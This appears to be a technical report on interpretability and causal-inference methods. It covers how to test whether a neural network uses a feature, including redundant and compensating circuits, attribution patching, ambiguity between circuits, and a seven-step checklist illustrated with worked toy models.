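| Circuit | Output | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: A OR B, both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Backup: A + B, with A = 1, and B becomes 1 only if A is 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Opposing: A + B, with A = 2 and B = −2 | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
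| Erasing: A + B, with A = 2, and B always computes −A | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

Opposing parts show up only when one is removed at a time, and redundant parts only when both are removed. A thorough search would have to try every combination, which soon becomes impossible as the number of parts grows. A network with only 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 trios.

Features can be redundant too. A classifier might flag a lesion if its border is irregular or its colour is uneven. If a lesion has both signs, correcting only one in the photograph doesn't change the result. But some lesions have only one sign, and correcting it in their photographs will show that the classifier uses it. The problem is serious only if the two signs almost always occur together, which is one reason Mueller advises using varied inputs.

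Another remedy is to restore parts as well as remove them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two procedures. The first takes an input on which the model does its task and replaces one activation with its value from an altered input. The second starts from the altered input and restores one original activation. If either of two parts is enough to produce the output (an OR), only the second procedure detects them, because replacing one part does nothing while restoring either brings the output back. If both parts are needed (an AND), only the first detects them, because replacing either destroys the output while restoring only one does nothing. Both procedures detect a part that adds to a sum.

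Chen and colleagues therefore classify the connections that only the first procedure finds as AND, those that only the second finds as OR, and those that both find as sums. The classification depends on each procedure's threshold for an important effect. If the two thresholds don't match, the method will misclassify some sums as ANDs or ORs.

In 2024 Mueller conceded that nobody had yet shown simultaneous redundancy of the Suzy-and-Billy kind in a large language model, since parts with similar roles usually add to each other's effects. Chen and colleagues have since reported that the OR connections they find in language models typically link several backup paths for the same function. Good evidence for backup and erasure already existed in 2023.

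### Networks that compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a seven-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. Each layer in turn adds its output to a running total, from which the model calculates a score for each possible next word. The researchers could therefore calculate how much a layer added directly to the score of the highest-scoring word. They then replaced that layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much the word's final score fell.

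For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also disrupt the layers after it. When the researchers removed an attention layer, which moves information between words, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some of the other layers, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it by less.

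In the middle of the network, these two responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, so removing a layer that adds 1 point would lower the score by only about 0.3. Because the compensation was partial, removing a part still gave some indication of its importance. Compensation also closely tracked the size of the removed layer's direct contribution, which explained 92 per cent of the variation in how much later layers compensated at layer 23 of 32.

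An earlier explanation was that networks learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model compensated even though it was trained without dropout. They suggest that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network, but describe this as conjecture.

Layers can also oppose each other even when nothing is removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the direction of each layer's contribution in seven families of language models. In five of them, neighbouring layers' contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. (Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.)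 If two neighbouring contributions are equally large, a value of −0.2 means the second undoes a fifth of the first.

This opposition comes from training. In one model it was absent 5 per cent of the way through training, had begun to appear by 21 per cent, and kept strengthening. When the researchers made a layer's contribution larger or smaller, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly. They also found a set of directions in which the next layer removed everything the previous layer had added.

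In those directions, the network behaves like the erasing circuit in the table. Changing the first layer's contribution has little lasting effect because the next layer adjusts to cancel it. As with suppressor variables, training produced the cancellation. But these are internal directions, and nobody has shown that the same happens to a feature such as a patient's age.

A related problem arises when researchers trace effects from one part of a network to the next, because one part can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first affecting the output. In one of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival. Mueller found that a search based only on the output had missed the parts that build up a number-sequence feature in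 a small language model. He found them by measuring effects on that feature instead.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching every part of a large network takes too long. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), a model with 70 billion parameters has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the network's gradients, which describe how the output responds to very small changes. For a part n, the estimate is

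estimated effect = (n on the altered input − n on the original input) × gradient of the output measure with respect to n.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two reasons why this estimate misses important parts. The first is saturation. If an activation is in a nearly flat region of the network's function, the gradient is close to zero, even though a larger change to the activation would affect the output.

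The second is near-cancellation. Suppose a part raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10 per cent too large, the estimated total effect is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the calculation once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. When the blocked layer carries the opposing effect, the direct effect is no longer cancelled. On a prompt about the country in which Barcelona lies, this corrected three of the most serious misses in a model with 12 billion parameters. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, so the other routes had cancelled most of it. The third part had no direct effect, so this cancellation does not explain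 why it was missed.

As with XOR, it matters when the absolute value is taken. Kramár and colleagues define a part's true importance as the absolute value of its average effect over many prompts, so a part that raises the output on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest counts as unimportant. They avoid this in their estimates by taking the absolute value for each prompt before averaging.

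They also propose a check for parts the estimates missed. It patches random groups of the remaining parts, compares the groups that contain a given part with those that don't, and calculates an upper limit on that part's effect. The calculation assumes that the effects of the parts in a group roughly add up. Redundant parts violate this assumption, so the check is least reliable for them.

### More than one circuit for the same XOR

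There may be no single answer to which parts a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They tested every circuit in it, meaning every selection of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. With the rest of the network removed, 85 of these circuits still computed XOR perfectly. On average, the neurons in each of the 85 could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways.

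They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent the steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and compared the outputs. They found 159 matches in which the outputs always agreed, including some for each algorithm, so interventions alone couldn't show which algorithm the network was following.

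As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

Part of the reason is that the first search tests only whether a circuit is sufficient by itself. When two parts are redundant, a circuit with either one passes. Removing a circuit from the full network tests whether the network needs it, which may rule out some of the candidates. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would resolve the ambiguity.

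No circuit can compute XOR from only one input bit, so all 85 circuits use both X1 and X2. A researcher would therefore conclude that the network uses both input bits whichever circuit they picked, but their conclusion about a particular hidden neuron could depend on that choice.

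## What to check before concluding that a feature is or is not used

Three small models from earlier sections are useful for trying out a procedure, because their formulas show the right answer.

- **Model A** outputs X1 XOR X2, where X1 and X2 are fair, independent bits. Its labels follow the same rule, except that 10 per cent are wrong at random.
- **Model B** outputs X1 − 2·X2. Within each class, both features are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5.
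- **Model C** outputs X2 alone, and its features are distributed as in model B.

Models A and B use X1, and model C does not. The label-conditioned test gives the wrong answer for all three when applied to X1 alone. The seven steps below are in the order a researcher would follow.

### 1. Say which meaning of "uses" is at issue

The three meanings from the start of this report give a different pattern of answers for each model.

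| Does the model use X1? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function depends on X1 | yes | yes | no |
| The output carries information about X1 within a class | no | no | yes |
| Changing X1 alone changes the average output | no | yes | no |

Given enough data, the label-conditioned test correctly answers the second question, such as whether a score reveals a patient's age beyond what the diagnosis reveals. Choosing a meaning of "used" first prevents a researcher from answering one question and reporting another, but it doesn't make the answer more reliable. The remaining steps concern the first meaning.

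### 2. Draw the graph and name the shared causes

The graph should include the feature, the label, the prediction and anything that might affect both the feature and something else the network responds to. For photographs, that could be the camera, the lighting, the hospital or how people chose the images.

For models B and C, the graph might show lighting as a shared cause of X1 and X2. For model A, it shows the label as a collider (X1 → L ← X2), so fixing the label links the two bits. In all three cases, this suggests fixing X2 as well.

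Drawing a causal graph helps only with causes that someone thinks of. The easiest case is a model that reads only ten numbers from a record, because the researcher can vary one number while fixing the other nine, and nothing else can affect the prediction.

### 3. Check that there is something to compare

For each label, the researcher should count the inputs and check how much the feature and the prediction vary. This reveals perfect predictions, saturated scores and features that the label determines. It can't reveal a prediction that would vary only on inputs missing from the dataset, such as very wide lesions.

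Among 1,000 inputs labeled 1, model A outputs 0 for about 100. Without the label noise, it would output 1 for all of them, so the test couldn't detect anything.

The researcher should repeat the check after fixing more features. About 500 of the 1,000 inputs have X2 = 0, and X1 is 1 in about 450 of these and 0 in about 50, which is enough for a comparison. Model C's output is constant once X2 is fixed. This resembles the perfect classifier, but here the constant output is informative because X1 keeps three quarters of its variance. It would not be informative if X2 were computed from X1, since fixing X2 might then confine X1 to a range where the output happens to be constant.

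### 4. Run a positive and a negative control

A positive control is a model built to use the feature. Penzel and Denzler, for example, trained cat and dog classifiers on biased photographs. When the bias was reversed, the accuracy of these classifiers fell from over 90 per cent to below 50, while the ordinary classifier stayed at about 90 per cent. This confirmed that the controls used the feature.

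The label-conditioned test uses only the feature, the label and the output, so the positive control can often be a formula applied to the recorded features instead of a trained network. If the test fails to detect the feature in the control, a negative result for the real model is very weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature. The sample may be too small, the statistical test unsuitable or the feature badly measured.

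A positive control shows only that the test can detect the kind of use the control imitates. The test would easily detect X1 in a control that outputs X1 plus noise, and the researcher might then trust the wrong verdicts on models A and B. A control that outputs X1 XOR X2 would reveal the problem with A.

A negative control is a feature that the model does not receive as input, such as an image's number in the archive. It is most useful if it is related to the model's inputs. For models B and C, a researcher could generate a random number that has a correlation of 0.5 with X2 and is otherwise unrelated to the features. Neither model receives this number, but within each class its correlation with the output is −0.43 for B and 0.5 for C, so in these data a correlation of that size is not evidence of use. Even if the test detects nothing for a negative control, the feature under test could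 still have a shared cause that the control lacks.

Models can serve as negative controls too. Reimers and colleagues cite a finding that networks with random weights produce saliency maps similar to those of trained networks, which suggests that a plausible-looking map is weak evidence. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) examines classifiers that predict from scores for human concepts, such as a bird's belly colour. It notes that random, meaningless concepts can give competitive accuracy, so accuracy does not show that a classifier uses the concepts its designers named.

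### 5. Test the feature alone, then with others fixed, then in pairs

After testing X1 alone, the researcher should hold both X2 and the label constant. Model A's output then equals X1 or its opposite, depending on X2, while model B's output rises exactly with X1 and model C's output is constant. All three verdicts are correct, provided that the test for model A treats the two values of X2 separately instead of averaging over them.

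A researcher who doesn't suspect X2 can pair X1 with every other recorded feature and test whether the output depends on the pair. This finds the XOR in model A but also gives a positive result for model C, so each positive pair needs a follow-up test with one of the two features fixed. With 30 recorded features, X1 has 29 possible partners, so a Bonferroni correction lowers a significance threshold of 0.05 to about 0.0017.

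Fixing an additional feature can make an unused feature appear to be used. Suppose that a network responds only to the area of the dark part of a lesion, that X1 is the area of the pale part, and that the two areas are unrelated. Testing X1 alone correctly shows no dependence. But if the researcher fixes the lesion's total area, a larger pale part means a smaller dark part, and X1 will appear to be used. The total area is a collider because both parts determine it, and the researcher can use the graph from step 2 to spot this and avoid fixing it. Fixing the dark area instead would give the right answer.

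### 6. Change the feature where possible

An intervention can distinguish model B from the lesion example above, because changing X1 alone changes the output only in model B. It also avoids errors from shared causes. For each intervention, the researcher should report the average absolute effect as well as the average signed effect, because the signed average is zero for model A. The largest effect and the share of inputs whose predicted class changes are also worth reporting.

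Penzel and Denzler object that conditional independence tests give only a yes or a no and don't show how the output responds to the feature. A statistically significant result from an intervention doesn't show this either. For example, they found an effect of the background that was significant but tiny.

If an edit changes more than the intended feature, the experiment can't isolate that feature's effect on the output. A sham edit, which uses the same software but leaves the feature alone, gives some idea of how much the editing itself affects the output. Interventions can also miss effects that occur only for rare inputs or for larger changes than the researcher tried. It may be impossible to change a patient's age in a photograph without changing other features, and the conclusion then has to be weaker.

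### 7. Replace "not significant" with a bound

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that an effect is absent or small, but an equivalence test can show that it is negligible. The researcher decides in advance which effects are too small to matter, for example correlations between −0.1 and 0.1. Two one-sided tests, each with a threshold of 0.05, then check whether the true correlation is above −0.1 and below 0.1. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies inside that range.

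Suppose the correlation across the 120 sparrow photographs had been 0.09. The 90 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.24. Because it extends beyond 0.1, the result would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1. If the true correlation were zero, about 850 photographs would give an 80 per cent chance of passing. A margin of 0.05 would require about 3,400 for the same chance.

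If the existing data are too few, the researcher can report the smallest effect the test would probably have detected, which for 120 photographs is a correlation of about 0.25.

If intervening on the feature in n randomly chosen inputs never changes the prediction, then with 95 per cent confidence the intervention would change the prediction for at most about 3/n of such inputs. With 300 inputs, this is 1 per cent. Flipping the first bit changes the output of the classifier that outputs 1 only when ten fair bits are all 1 in one input out of 512, so a researcher would need to flip that bit in about 1,500 inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing any effect.

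Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, give the theoretical reason for putting a bound on the effect size. A pointwise consistent method converges to the right answer as the sample grows, but the sample size it needs may depend on the unknown true distribution. With a uniformly consistent method, one sample size is enough to limit the error whatever the distribution. Faithfulness allows dependences of any size above zero, so at every sample size some real effects are too weak to detect. Researchers can therefore control the error in concluding that an effect is no larger than 0.1, but not in concluding that there is no effect at all.

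Equivalence tests solve only problems of sample size. With 1,000 photographs of one class, the interval for the correlation between X1 and model B's output would typically run from about −0.05 to 0.05. That result would pass the test, but a researcher would be wrong to infer that model B hardly uses X1. It is better to apply the test to the dependence with X2 fixed, or to the average size of the change after an intervention.

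### The three models side by side

| Check | A: X1 XOR X2 | B: X1 − 2·X2 | C: X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer for X1 | used | used | not used |
| Output varies with the label fixed | yes, for 10 per cent of inputs | yes, variance 3 | yes, variance 1 |
| Control that outputs X1 plus noise | detected | detected | detected |
| Unseen number related to X2 | no test needed | correlation −0.43 | correlation 0.5 |
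| X1 alone, label fixed | no dependence (wrong) | correlation 0 (wrong) | correlation 0.5 (wrong) |
| X1 with X2 and the label fixed | dependence (right) | correlation 1 (right) | no dependence (right) |
| X1 and X2 as a pair | dependence | dependence | dependence |
| Change X1 alone: average change | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Change X1 alone: average size of change | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(The change is from 0 to 1 in model A and an increase of 1 in models B and C. The unseen number is unnecessary for A because the bits are unrelated before the label is fixed.)

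The correction is usually harder than it looks in the table, because the researcher has to know about X2 and measure it. For three-bit parity, the researcher also has to fix X3. More data do not help with parity, but they do help with weak effects. Lee and colleagues tested one bit at a time when the output was 1 if exactly one of three bits was 1. They recovered only 28 per cent of the relevant variables from 100 examples, but all of them from 1,000.

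The effects of two nearly identical features are hard to measure separately. If X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.99, fixing X2 leaves X1 with only 2 per cent of its variance, so measuring X1's own effect with the same precision takes about 50 times as many inputs as it would if the two were uncorrelated. If the features are identical throughout the dataset, it can't be used to separate their effects.

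### Which violations the data can reveal

Zhang and Spirtes (2008) show in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* that data can reveal some failures of faithfulness but not others. They assume the causal Markov condition and compare the dependences and independences in the data with those that each possible graph implies. A violation is detectable if no graph matches exactly, since faithfulness must then have failed, but undetectable if a wrong graph matches.

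Their example of a detectable violation is a noisy version of model A. Two people each flip a fair coin, and a bell rings with probability 0.8 if the coins differ and 0.2 if they match. Any two of the three variables are independent but become dependent once the third is fixed. No graph of three variables implies exactly this pattern. Someone who recorded both coins and the bell could therefore detect the failure of faithfulness, but someone who recorded only one coin and the bell could not.

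Model B is like the example in which birth control pills affect thrombosis both directly and by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects cancel out, a wrong graph matches the data. With a trained model we can reject that graph, as with the risk score, but rejecting it doesn't prove that the model uses X1. The example of the pale and dark areas produces the same pattern of dependence, with the lesion's total area in place of X2. The network in that example does not use X1.

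Recording another variable can make a cancellation detectable. Zhang and Spirtes add blood flow between pregnancy and thrombosis, so that pregnancy affects thrombosis only by slowing the blood. If the two routes from pills to thrombosis still cancel, no graph of the four variables matches the data. Similarly, if lighting links X1 and X2 in model B, recording the lighting makes the violation detectable.

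One theorem assumes that the true graph satisfies the Markov condition and that removing any arrow would break it. Under these assumptions, every undetectable violation of faithfulness involves a triangle, meaning three variables with an arrow between each pair, in which effects cancel out. Graphs with few arrows have few triangles, so they are safer. This helps only a little with neural networks, because two features form a triangle with the prediction whenever the network uses both and one affects the other.

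Model C does not violate faithfulness. If the researcher hasn't recorded X2, the remaining data match a graph in which X1 causes the prediction, and the researcher can't detect the mistake from those data. Another variable can sometimes help, as the circle did in the simulation by Sani and colleagues, but many methods for inferring causal graphs assume no hidden common causes. Yi and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of all twelve methods in their comparison.

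Zhang and Spirtes also recommend a conservative version of the PC algorithm, which can return "don't know". Suppose X and Z are each directly linked to Y but not to each other. Under faithfulness, X and Z are independent either when nothing is fixed or when Y is fixed, but not both. The original algorithm relies on whichever independence it finds first, while the conservative version checks for both and returns "don't know" if both hold.

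In simulations by Joseph Ramsey, the conservative version was more accurate than the original even when faithfulness held. Zhang and Spirtes attribute this to near-violations of faithfulness, which are hard to distinguish from actual violations in a finite sample. Zhalama, Zhang and Mayer likewise found that making such algorithms more robust to unfaithfulness helped when faithfulness was not exactly violated. For the same reason, tests of feature use should allow a third verdict, "undecided". This may be the most accurate conclusion when X1 seems unused on its own but used with X2 fixed, and no intervention is possible.

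### What 30 million runs on time series suggest

The largest experiment on violated assumptions, *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026), comes from the research group in Jena where Reimers and Denzler developed the label-conditioned test. The group tested ten methods that infer causal graphs from time series, such as repeated measurements of several connected quantities. They ran the methods about 30 million times on artificial data with 33 kinds of violation, each at five levels of severity. The violations included hidden common causes, measurement noise, missing data and effects that cancel out.

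Each method's score measures the errors in its graph, so lower is better. For delayed effects, the best single method averaged 0.41, compared with 0.58 for simple correlations between the series. PCMCI, which relies on conditional independence tests as the label-conditioned test does, scored 0.60. This may be partly because half of the datasets contained immediate effects, which PCMCI does not test for. A later version that tests for them scored 0.54.

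Some of the other results are relevant to feature-use tests:

- A weighted combination of the methods scored 0.36, better than any one of them. This supports running several statistical tests, although the researchers had trained the combination on data with the same kinds of violation.
- When the best method could not look far enough into the past to find all the causes, its score worsened from 0.41 to 0.78. Letting it look too far back worsened the score only to 0.43. Leaving out real causes is probably also the costlier mistake in a feature-use test, except when the additional feature is a collider.
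- One method scored 0.45 with its best settings but 0.63 on average over all the settings tried. In practice nobody knows which settings are best, so researchers should choose them before seeing the results, or report several.

The scores do not carry over to feature-use tests, because these methods had to recover a whole graph, while a feature-use test concerns one arrow whose direction is already known. The study also did not test XOR. Stein and colleagues generated each variable as a sum of effects from single variables, so no interaction could occur, and they plan to add XOR and deterministic relations later. The results also cannot show which violation is worst, because the researchers set the range of severity separately for each kind.

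Their method of increasing a violation step by step is easy to reuse. For example, a researcher with 200 photographs of one class could generate outputs X1 − c·X2 and gradually raise c to strengthen the cancellation.

| c | Correlation of X1 with the output | Chance of detecting X1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | over 99 per cent |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 77 per cent |
| 1.8 | 0.06 | 15 per cent |
| 2 | 0 | 5 per cent, by chance alone |

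This shows how close to exact cancellation the effects can come before the test stops being useful.

### How to word the conclusion

A conclusion should name the output, the data and the features that the researcher held fixed. The numbers in these examples are invented.

| Checks passed | Wording |
|---|---|
| Dependence with the label fixed | "Among patients with the same diagnosis, the score carries information about age. We have not shown that the classifier uses age." |
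| Dependence remains with likely shared causes fixed, and the negative controls show none | "The score still varies with age after we fix diagnosis, lesion size and camera. The classifier probably uses age, unless something we did not record explains the link." |
| Changing the feature changes the output, and a sham edit does not | "The classifier uses coloured patches. Adding one to 300 photographs changed the melanoma score by 0.12 on average, and a sham edit changed it by less than 0.01." |
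| No significant dependence, and nothing else | "We could not tell whether the classifier uses lesion symmetry. Our test would probably have missed a correlation below 0.25." |
| Equivalence test passed, alone and with other features fixed, and the positive controls worked | "Any correlation between symmetry and the score is smaller than 0.1, including when we fix size and colour. The classifier could still use symmetry in combination with features we did not test." |
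| The intervention never changes the prediction | "Changing symmetry in 300 randomly chosen photographs never changed the diagnosis. With 95 per cent confidence, changes of this kind would affect at most 1 per cent of such photographs." |
| The model has no access to the feature | "The classifier does not use the image number, because it never receives it." |
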